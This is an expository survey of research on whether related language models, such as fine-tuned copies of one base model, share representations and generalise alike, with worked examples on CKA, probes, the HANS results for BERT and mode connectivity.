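# Do models that share learned representations generalise alike across deployment contexts?

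## What does it mean for models to share representations and to generalise alike?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on an enormous amount of general text until it predicts the next word well. The result is called a base model. In fine-tuning, the same developers, or anyone else with access to the base model, train it further on a much smaller dataset for one task or style of behaviour. For example, a phone company might fine-tune a base model on a few thousand past conversations with its customers. Pretraining is far more expensive than fine-tuning, so relatively few organisations do it and many others build on their work.

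Models come in families. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 tagged descendants of just four small base models there. *Anatomy* found a "family resemblance" among relatives, though the drift it describes is in things like licences, supported languages and documentation, which reveal little about behaviour. The members of a family all start from identical weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), but it is much less clear how far this makes them behave alike on inputs unlike those they were trained or tested on.

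Anyone who tests one model and deploys related ones is relying on them to generalise alike. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks across five model families from 32.21% to 39.91%, so safety tests of the original models would have underestimated how vulnerable the fine-tuned ones were. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer skip independent external evaluation of a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the European Commission, the code concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

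### The basic vocabulary

Training a model involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. The seed is a number that fixes these choices. If a developer runs the same code on the same data with two different seeds, the two runs produce different weights.

When a model processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. These activations are the model's representation of the input at that layer. If a layer has 4,096 units, its representation of "How do I reset my router?", taken at the last word, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The later part of the network, called the readout, turns that list into an output.

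A direction is a line in activation space along which some property varies. Suppose harmful requests tend to lie further along a vector *w* than harmless ones. Then the dot product *w · h*, where *h* is the activation vector for a request, works as a rough score for harmfulness. A linear probe is a simple classifier of this kind: researchers collect activations for a few hundred labelled requests, fit *w* and a threshold, and check whether the score sorts new requests correctly. (The property need not sit in any one unit, and a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.)

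The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless requests 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

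Probes can show how much of a fine-tuned model's performance comes from its base model. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) tests this on the task of distinguishing human text from text written by AI systems absent from the training data. A linear probe on a model not fine-tuned for the task scored 0.752, compared with 0.831 for a fully fine-tuned detector and 0.5 for chance. About three quarters of the detector's advantage over chance was therefore already present in the base model's activations. In a like-for-like comparison, the fine-tuned version still scored higher on four of five architectures.

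McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, call a test in-distribution if its examples are new to the model but come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. A distribution shift is a move from the first to the second, and it can reduce accuracy sharply. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model OPT 30B got 86.0% right on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but only 49.7% on PAWS, which pairs sentences that have nearly the same words and often different meanings. Every model in that study did badly on at least one test set, but no test set was hard for all of them.

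A deployment context is the whole setting in which a model is used: its instructions, the format of its inputs, the tools it can call and the subject matter. It covers more than the source of the test questions. The same model might answer billing questions in a chat window, where it is told to discuss nothing else, and also run commands on a programmer's computer.

### Three senses of sharing

Saying that two models "share representations" can mean several things. The easiest to establish is that both models started from the same pretrained weights. That alone does not establish how much of what they learned in pretraining survived fine-tuning.

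Two models have similar geometry if their current activations arrange inputs in roughly the same pattern, so that requests close together in one model's activation space are also close together in the other's. The patterns can match even if one is rotated or the units are in a different order. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many formal measures of this similarity.

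The claim that two models have the same mechanism is stronger, since it means that both get from input to output by the same computation, and it is harder to define precisely. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond: they do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space. Two components can match in only some of these respects.

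Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can learn different mechanisms for the same task. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 100 times on the same MNLI data with different seeds. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the copies used syntax to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while the rest used something close to word overlap, so they tended to judge that "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer".

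Similar mechanisms can also appear in models with no common ancestor. Trott studied four of the smaller sizes of Pythia, a set of open language models, each of which researchers had pretrained several times with different seeds. He searched for attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that attend mainly to the immediately preceding word or word fragment. Such heads appeared in all four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their location in the network varied more. Trott notes that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head is for, so this is evidence of a similar component more than proof of a common mechanism.

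Models can also have similar geometry without common ancestry. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks separately on artificial statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. They then took two networks that had generalised badly after fine-tuning and trained them further, with a penalty that pulled their activations at one layer towards those of a network that had generalised well (the teacher). They kept the penalty during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the hard part of the new task rose from about 0.07 to 0.28 for one network and 0.27 for the other, although neither shared pretrained weights with the teacher. As a control, Yang and Park trained the weak networks to imitate the teacher's outputs instead. Agreement on the most likely next token rose from 81% to 83–84%, but accuracy on the hard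 part did not change. These networks are tiny and their data artificial, but copying activations also helped in two of the Pythia models.

A shared geometry may still go unused. The networks in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) formed a joint representation of cities that served several pretraining tasks, so fine-tuning on one task should also update what a network can do on the others. For some tasks it did not. When the experimenters fine-tuned a seven-task network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks, some pairs gave worse results than the better of the two tasks alone. The paper suggests that training on these tasks works through "hidden spaces" that probes and similar tools miss. If this hypothesis is right, a researcher who finds matching geometry could be wrong to infer a matching mechanism.

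### Three senses of generalising alike

"Generalising alike" is just as ambiguous. The most common evidence that two models behave alike is equal average scores on some test. This is weak evidence, because two models that each score 90% could make their errors on entirely different items, so that on 20% of the test one is right and the other is wrong.

Two classifiers that each get 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right can agree on anywhere from 68 to all 100 of them. They agree on all 100 if they fail on the same 16 questions, and on only 68 if they have no errors in common. In general, as Klabunde and colleagues set out, the rate of disagreement can lie anywhere between the difference of the two error rates and their sum (up to a limit of 1), which here is 0 to 32%. If the errors were statistically independent, the classifiers would agree on about 73% of questions (0.84² + 0.16²).

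Giving the same answer to each input is therefore a more demanding kind of likeness, and a tester has to measure it separately. The fine-tuned copies of BERT all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, and on average two copies chose the same label 93.1% of the time. This is far above the minimum for two models with that accuracy, which is about 68% even with MNLI's three labels.

Models that behave alike on one set of inputs may differ on another. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned language models of several sizes to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The models looked "almost interchangeable" on experiments like those in their training data. On eighteen held-out experiments, eight of the models had prediction errors ranging from 0.788 to 1.033. After fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model ten times larger had an advantage of only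 0.014 on familiar experiments, but 0.104 on unfamiliar ones. These models were not closely related, so the result is not direct evidence about model families, but it shows that a test can hide real differences between models.

A deployer often needs to know whether two models' behaviour changes in the same way when the context changes. Suppose assistant A refuses 95% of dangerous requests in a chat window and 70% once it has access to tools, while assistant B refuses 85% and then 60%. Their scores differ in both settings, but both drop by 25 points, so someone who had tested A in both settings could have predicted B's drop from A's. Now suppose assistant C refuses 95% in both settings. C scores the same as A in the chat window, but A's results would be a poor guide to how C behaves with tools.

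The BERT copies show that this problem occurs in practice. They had nearly equal averages and mostly identical answers on familiar examples, but their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

This affects how to read the European rule about "similarly safe or safer" models. The rule requires, among other things, that the new model score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which is a comparison of averages. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. These other conditions have to cover everything that an average can hide, and how well they do so depends on how thoroughly the developer looks for differences. The choice of test can also affect the result. *Safety Measurements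 for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used prompts from several safety benchmarks and several ways of judging the answers, and found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning could change with either choice.

### Four comparisons

The evidence comes from four kinds of comparison between related models. Each kind varies something different, so a result from one may not apply to another.

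| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | Base model and fine-tuning data | Random choices during fine-tuning | Two copies of a base model, both fine-tuned on the same support conversations |
| New data | Base model | Fine-tuning data | One copy fine-tuned for customer support, another for writing code |
| Different pretraining run | Architecture and pretraining data, in the cleanest studies | The base model itself | Two base models that a laboratory pretrains from one recipe with different seeds |
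| Several contexts | All the weights | Instructions, input format, tools or subject | One support model in a chat window and in an agent that can change customers' accounts |

Comparing copies of a model that differ only in the fine-tuning seed shows how much their behaviour varies by chance. If two such copies disagree on some kind of input, a similar disagreement between models with different fine-tuning data could be due to chance rather than the data.

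Most related models in deployment share a base model and differ in their fine-tuning data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card template with a notice that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models. This is a sensible default for a safety card, but which properties transfer, and how often, is an empirical question.

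Models from separate pretraining runs can share a training recipe, but they don't start fine-tuning from the same base model. Yang and Park's 278 networks are the cleanest example. They differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, and their final pretraining losses (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to work out the angle between two lines drawn between cities, using examples in which all the cities were in the Americas or all were elsewhere. On test questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most networks did well on new questions of the familiar type, with a median accuracy of 0.89, whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the networks with fourteen different seeds each, and found that the fine-tuning seed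 mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for networks near the border between success and failure. In this setting, then, how one fine-tuned model generalised was a much better guide to other models fine-tuned from the same base than to models whose bases shared only a recipe, though the BERT result is a reason not to expect this everywhere.

When one model is used in several contexts, its weights are identical in each, so any systematic difference in behaviour must come from the input, perhaps because different inputs activate different mechanisms. Such differences limit what testers can infer from a related model. If a model behaves differently in a chat window than with tools attached, then testing its closest relative in a chat window cannot establish how either model behaves with tools.

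## If two models have similar representations, must they behave alike?

Models with similar representations don't have to behave alike. Two networks can compute identical activations on every input and still give different outputs, because the output also depends on the readout. Networks with quite different activations can also give identical outputs on every input. Under some definitions, similar representations do guarantee similar function, and some of the apparent disagreement between results comes from researchers using the same terms to mean different things.

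### How researchers measure similarity

Two models' units can be in different orders and their layers can have different widths, so many measures compare relations between inputs instead of individual activations. Researchers run the same *N* inputs through both models. For each model, they make an *N* × *N* table, called a representational similarity matrix, of how similar every pair of inputs is in that model's activation space. They then compare the two matrices.

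Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most popular ways to do this, and Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, give a compact statement of it. Let *R* be the matrix whose *N* rows are one model's activation vectors. In the linear version of CKA, that model's similarity matrix is *S* = *RR*ᵀ, so entry (*i*, *j*) is the dot product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j*. With *S*′ for the other model:

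CKA(*S*, *S*′) = HSIC(*S*, *S*′) / √( HSIC(*S*, *S*) × HSIC(*S*′, *S*′) )

HSIC(*S*, *S*′) = tr(*S H S*′ *H*) / (*N* − 1)²

HSIC is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, the matrix *H* = *I* − (1/*N*)**11**ᵀ subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In effect, CKA centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the centred tables are proportional.

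CKA is unchanged by rotating a model's activations, reordering its units, shifting every activation by the same vector or multiplying them all by one constant, but it changes if one direction is stretched more than the others. Some older measures are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, but Klabunde and colleagues relay the objection that if a layer has more units than there are test inputs, such a measure counts all full-rank representations as equivalent. CKA also does not use the readout weights, and this omission matters a lot.

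The score also depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose a network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and has one hidden unit and one output. Its input weights are *W*₁ = [1, *a*] and its readout weight is *W*₂ = 1, so its activation and its output both equal *x*₁ + *a x*₂. Both are 1 on the input (1, 0), whatever the value of *a*, but both equal *a* on (0, 1). If a developer trains and tests only on inputs with *x*₂ = 0, the data don't determine *a*, and a copy with *a* = 0 would pass the same tests as a copy with *a* = 5.

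With a single hidden unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' activations. On the familiar inputs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), both networks have activations of 1, 2 and 3, so CKA is 1. On the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the activations are 1, 0, −1, 0 in one network and 1, 5, −1, −5 in the other, and CKA falls to about 0.04. A researcher who used only the familiar inputs would report a perfect match, even though the networks' activations differ on (0, 1).

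CKA scores for real models also vary with the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) computed CKA between pairs of 64 image models on 23 datasets. Scores varied most across datasets for pairs with middling average similarity. The relative similarity of model pairs was more consistent across datasets among self-supervised models (which learn from images without labels) than among models trained to classify images or to match them with text.

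### Same outputs, different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much a network's representation can vary once its training outputs are fixed. They studied two-layer linear networks, in which the hidden activations are *h* = *W*₁*x* and the output is *W*₂*h*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, where *Q* is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden activations to *Qh* but leaves the output the same on every input, because *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. CKA can't detect the change if *Q* is a rotation, but it can drop if *Q* stretches some directions more than others, even though behaviour is exactly the same.

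This freedom is large. On a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly and arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, and reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set.

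Some solutions link representation and behaviour more closely. Braun and colleagues sort the weight settings that minimise training error into four nested or overlapping kinds, according to what else they minimise.

| Solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarity matrix of the training inputs | Outputs in input directions absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost free | Free |
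| Least-squares | Size of the overall map *W*₂*W*₁ | Almost free | Fixed |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the training activations and of the readout weights | Fixed | Free |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of all the weights | Fixed | Fixed |

All four combinations occur, so fixing the representation of the training inputs doesn't determine what a network does on other inputs. For example, if the network with *W*₁ = [1, *a*] is trained only on the input (1, 0) with target 1, every value of *a* gives a minimum-representation-norm solution. Least-squares and minimum-weight-norm solutions require *a* = 0. All copies would then output 0 for the input (0, 1), although that could still be wrong.

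Braun and colleagues argue that robustness to noise in the weights can lead a network to a fixed representation. Noise in *W*₁ disturbs the activations, and the readout multiplies the disturbance by *W*₂, so larger readout weights produce larger errors. Noise in *W*₂ causes errors in proportion to the size of the activations. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is proportional, apart from an added constant, to the sum of the squared size of the training activations and the squared size of the readout weights. Minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this sum.

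In a network with one hidden unit, one input of 1 and a target of 1, the weights must be *W*₁ = *q* and *W*₂ = 1/*q* for some *q*. Under weight noise, the quantity to minimise is *q*² + 1/*q*², which is about 9.1 when *q* is 3 and reaches its minimum of 2 when *q* is 1 or −1. The two remaining solutions differ only in sign, which CKA ignores. In larger networks the activations can still rotate, but their similarity matrix is fixed.

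Noise in the inputs has no such effect on the representation, because it reaches the output only through the product *W*₂*W*₁, in which *Q* cancels. Test error also depends only on that product, so neither good generalisation nor robustness to noisy inputs shows that a network has a particular representation. Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for small weights in training may partly explain why separately trained networks have similar representations when they do. Their analysis does not establish which solution a given training method reaches, and it is exact only for linear networks. In the digit-recognition network, though, rescaling the neurons or adding useless ones left the outputs unchanged but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as the linear theory would suggest.

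*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows the same problem with a much more modest change than stretching by an arbitrary *Q*, which may seem contrived. It describes four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly, whatever angle the first neuron prefers. When the neurons are tested on the four compass points, the similarity between neighbouring points is 0 if the preferred directions line up with the compass and 0.5 if they sit 45 degrees off. Linear CKA between these two codes works out at about 0.82 on those four inputs, although the codes are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike.

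### Same representation, different outputs

Conversely, two networks can represent every input identically but behave differently, and this case matters more when models share a base model. Suppose both networks have a hidden layer that copies the input, (*x*₁, *x*₂), but one has readout weights [1, 0] and the other [1, 5]. Their representations match on every input, so CKA is 1 on any set of varied inputs. Both networks output 1 on (1, 0), but on (0, 1) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 5.

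Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, as it does in this example. A developer could produce such a pair by freezing a base model and training two new readouts on data in which *x*₂ never varies.

Two models that share a representation and have linear readouts must agree on a new input if its activation vector is a weighted sum of activation vectors on which they already agree. If the two networks had also agreed on (1, 1), they would have had to agree on (0, 1), since (0, 1) is (1, 1) minus (1, 0). A narrow fine-tuning set might leave many directions of a 4,096-unit layer untested. For a middle layer of a language model, the condition holds only approximately at best, because the computation after that layer is nonlinear.

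### Do similar outputs imply similar representations?

Testers often see a model's outputs and not its activations, so it would be useful to infer one from the other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for models that compute the probability of an output *y*, such as a label or the next word, from an activation vector *f*(*x*) and a fixed vector *g*(*y*) for each possible output:

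*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp( *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) )

The last layer of GPT-2 and similar language models has this form. Earlier work showed that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether a similar result holds when the probabilities are close but not identical.

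Two models can have very different representations even when the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is small. A proof of this constructs two models whose output vectors all have length *ρ*. The second model has the same clusters of inputs in a different arrangement, so "cat" might sit next to "dog" in one model and next to "ship" in the other. As *ρ* grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the same label, and how they rank the unlikely labels hardly affects the divergence. In a simulated pair, KL divergence fell from 0.887 at *ρ* = 3 to 0.0001 at *ρ* = 18, but the mean canonical correlation between their activations, which is 1 for linearly equivalent representations, never rose above 0.001.

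Rearrangements like this also occur in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses, although their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18). But the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, which is not small. The pair is therefore evidence that training can rearrange clusters, but it doesn't show how often this happens between models with nearly equal outputs.

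Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter measure of distance between models' output distributions, under which models that are close enough must have similar representations. It compares log-probabilities, so it treats one chance in a thousand as very different from one in a million. If two models are within *ε* of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only if *ε* is below 1/(2*M*), or about 0.0001 for a layer with 4,096 units, and even the small CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart to meet this condition. More encouragingly, in experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations.

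Comparing two models' top answers therefore tells us little about the geometry of their representations. Full log-probabilities would be better evidence, but they would have to match very closely, and the theory covers only the last layer.

### When similar representations do guarantee similar function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This does not contradict the example with readouts [1, 0] and [1, 5], because they define both kinds of similarity in terms of information.

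They call two representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ of an input *X* representationally similar if neither contains anything about *X* that the other lacks:

*I*(*X*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) = *I*(*X*; *Z*₁ | *Z*₂) = 0

Here *I*(*X*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) is the information that *Z*₂ adds about *X* beyond what *Z*₁ provides. The equation means that each representation is as good as the other for reconstructing the input. The two are functionally similar for a task *Y* if the same equation holds with *Y* in place of *X*. If the correct answer *Y* is a function of the input, a representation can't hold extra information about *Y* without holding extra information about *X*. So two representations that are equally informative about *X* are equally informative about every such *Y*. The converse is false, because two models might both keep the information a task requires but discard different irrelevant details.

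"Functionally similar" in this sense means that an ideal readout could do equally well with either representation, regardless of the readouts the models actually have. The networks with readouts [1, 0] and [1, 5] have the same hidden layer, so by this definition they are functionally similar for every task, even though they output 0 and 5 on (0, 1). Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean the actual map from inputs to outputs, so for them the two networks have different functions.

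Whether two representations count as similar also depends on the definition. An invertible *Q* destroys no information, so Almudévar and Ortega count a network's activations before and after the change as similar, although CKA between them may be low. They define similarity relative to a chosen family of transformations, such as rotations alone or any linear map plus a shift. Allowing more transformations can only raise the score. In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked their score for rotation plus rescaling (*R*² = 0.937), so one can read it roughly as a measure of how well a rotated and rescaled copy of one representation matches the other.

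Their guarantee also depends on the distribution of inputs, because conditional information is an average over that distribution. If *x*₂ is always 0, the networks with *a* = 0 and *a* = 5 carry exactly the same information, and the theorem applies to them. If *x*₂ varies, the first network's hidden unit carries *x*₁ and the second's carries *x*₁ + 5*x*₂, so the networks are no longer similar and the theorem does not apply. If a researcher shows that two models are similar on familiar inputs, the guarantee therefore does not extend to unfamiliar ones.

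Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 58 image models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They used a technique called stitching, which trains an adapter to feed one network's activations into another network's readout, and counted functional similarity as high if this preserved more than 95% of the accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance of meeting this threshold also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity met it too. They compared only networks of the same broad type and included no transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Successful stitching is encouraging for anyone who wants to move a classifier from one model to another, but it is much weaker evidence about how the two models will behave with their existing readouts.

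### Do models converge on one representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that models' representations become more similar as the models become larger and more capable, even if they have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. On this view, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are both partial views of the same world, so good models of images and good models of text should recover the same structure. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by checking whether two models place the same data points close together.

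Models fine-tuned from one base may be alike simply because they share that base, so the hypothesis matters most for models pretrained separately. If it is right, the large differences Yang and Park found among 278 tiny networks might shrink in bigger models.

The main challenge is about measurement. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reanalysed the evidence with a correction for chance. They shuffled one model's inputs to remove any real correspondence, then measured how high the similarity score still got. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that larger models and pooling scores over many layers can inflate raw scores. After the correction, CKA largely stopped rising with model size, but measures that count the nearest neighbours an input has in common in two models kept rising. As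 models get larger, they therefore increasingly share the same nearest neighbours for a given input, but the distances to those neighbours do not become similar in the same way.

Gröger and colleagues' narrower claim, that models converge only on these local neighbourhoods, is called the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* argues instead that models share only coarse structure, because the overlap between neighbours collapses on larger test sets. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of this collapse to the test becoming stricter, since an input's ten nearest neighbours among a million images are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. It also argues that the rival hypotheses differ partly because each relies on a different criterion of alignment. For independently trained models, it finds that the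 training procedure and objective determine which criteria the models meet reliably from run to run.

Architecture alone can produce a lot of similarity. In a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.864 for randomly initialised models and only 0.612 for trained ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that transformers start out alike and training makes them less so, leaving models that represent their inputs similarly but reason differently. Because CKA is so sensitive to chance and to the choice of inputs, I would put less weight on the fall than on the high starting point. Since untrained models can score higher, a raw CKA of 0.6 between two trained models is poor evidence that they learned the same thing.

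*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based tests can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to every dog in a test set, it might represent dogs, or it might represent dogs and foxes at dusk, and the test can't distinguish these if it contains no foxes. Similarly, a test can't distinguish the hidden units *x*₁ and *x*₁ + 5*x*₂ if *x*₂ is 0 in every input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports no consensus on what the models would be converging to, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the underlying events Huh and colleagues describe are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge to them.

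If the strong version were true, two large models would have the same geometry on all inputs, and a suitable readout could do any given task equally well with either model. The models' own readouts might still give different answers, depending on how developers had trained them. Fine-tuned copies of a single base model can already differ sharply on unfamiliar sentences, as the BERT models did.

If models' representations converge only locally, we would expect the models to agree most where behaviour depends on similarity to nearby examples. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest known input would often give the same answer with either model's representations. A linear readout applied far from its training data depends on distances and angles across the whole space, and the evidence that these converge is weaker.

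The observed link between similarity and behaviour also depends on the dataset. Ciernik and colleagues compared image models and found that pairs with more similar representations had more similar accuracy on single-domain datasets. The correlation varied widely on datasets that mixed domains, and it was consistently low on specialised datasets such as medical images.

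## Do copies of one base model fine-tuned on the same data generalise alike?

Copies of a base model that differ only in the fine-tuning seed behave similarly on inputs that resemble their training data. The evidence is mixed for unfamiliar inputs. Copies of BERT often gave opposite answers to simple questions about sentence structure, while copies of some recent language models have almost the same pattern of refusals.

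### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues gave each of their hundred copies of BERT a new classifier. This small layer uses BERT's representation of two sentences to predict whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. They then trained BERT and the classifier together for three passes through the MNLI training data. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples differed between copies.

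The copies' scores on MNLI were nearly equal (83.6% to 84.8%), partly because the copies often got the same examples right or wrong. Of 9,815 new examples, all hundred copies were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526, some of which are arguably mislabelled. The copies split evenly on only eight examples.

The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, when the second sentence reuses the words of the first, it usually follows from the first, so a model can do well by checking only for word overlap. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", but the wrong answer if the second sentence is "The nurse thanked the pilot". HANS contains both kinds of pair, so a model that used only this shortcut would score 100% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first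 and 0% on pairs where it doesn't.

HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. One is assuming that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, for example that "The guard beside the singer laughed" entails "The singer laughed". The other is assuming that a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, for example that "If the guard slept, the singer left" entails "The guard slept". "Contradicts" and "neither" count as the same answer in HANS, so guessing would get 50% right.

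Where the shortcuts gave the right answer, the copies' average accuracy was between 96% and 99%. Where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, it was 5% for unbroken runs, 13% for grammatical units and 28% for shared words. The copies were fairly consistent on everything except the shared-word pairs, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across copies. These pairs come in five types (the examples below are new but have the same form).

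| Type | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The pilot thanked the nurse | The nurse thanked the pilot | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The pilot behind the nurse saw the guards | The guards saw the nurse | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The pilots called the nurse who the guards saw | The nurse called the guards | 9% | 67% | 33% |
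| Conjunction | The guards saw the pilot and the nurse | The pilot saw the nurse | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The pilot was thanked by the nurse | The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The copy that scored 0% on swapped sentences labelled every one an entailment, so it disagreed with the best copy on about two thirds of them.

The copies did not diverge on the passive sentences, which are just as unfamiliar. All hundred got almost every passive pair that is not an entailment wrong. They were right on at least 99% of the passive pairs that are entailments, so they must have labelled nearly every passive pair an entailment, no matter who thanked whom. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore lead every copy to make the same mistake instead of making the copies disagree.

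McCoy and colleagues suggest that the variation is likely due to the loss having many local minima, but they did not test this explanation. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which any small change makes the loss worse. If several minima fit MNLI equally well, which one a copy ends up in depends on chance.

### Do the copies sit in separate valleys?

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for separate minima by blending the weights of pairs of copies, including the MNLI models that McCoy and colleagues had released. If the copies have weights *θ*_A and *θ*_B, the blended model has weights

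*θ*(*α*) = *α θ*_A + (1 − *α*) *θ*_B

At *α* = 1 this is copy A, at *α* = 0 it is copy B, and at *α* = 0.5 each weight is the average of the two. The experimenters moved *α* from 0 to 1 and measured the loss of the blended models on ordinary MNLI examples. If the loss never rises along the way, the copies are linearly connected, a property known as linear mode connectivity. If it does rise, there is a barrier between them, and its height is

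max over *α* of [ *L*(*θ*(*α*)) − *α L*(*θ*_A) − (1 − *α*) *L*(*θ*_B) ]

where *L* is the loss. In words, this is the most by which a blended model's loss exceeds the matching weighted average of the two copies' own losses.

The network with one hidden unit that had to map an input of 1 to an output of 1 is a simple example. Two of its solutions, *W*₁ = *W*₂ = 1 and *W*₁ = *W*₂ = −1, compute the same function. But halfway between them both weights are 0, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 1, which gives a barrier of height 1.

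A barrier alone is poor evidence that two copies behave differently, since flipping the signs of units or reordering them can create one. Juneja and colleagues used an existing method to search for a reordering of neurons that would align the copies better, but it kept the original order. They concede that they may have missed other reorderings.

They first compared the five copies that did best on the shared-word part of HANS with the five that did worst. The good copies were well connected to each other, as were the bad ones, but the loss tended to rise between a good copy and a bad one, even though it was measured on ordinary MNLI examples, on which all the copies do about equally well.

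To sort all the copies, they used a stricter measure called the convexity gap, the highest barrier between any two points on the line, so it also counts a bump in the loss partway along. Grouping copies with small gaps between them produced two clusters. Copies in the smaller cluster mostly ignored word order, while those in the larger one were sensitive to syntax. A copy's position relative to the two cluster centres predicted its accuracy on the shared-word pairs much better than the sharpness of its minimum (how quickly the loss rises around it).

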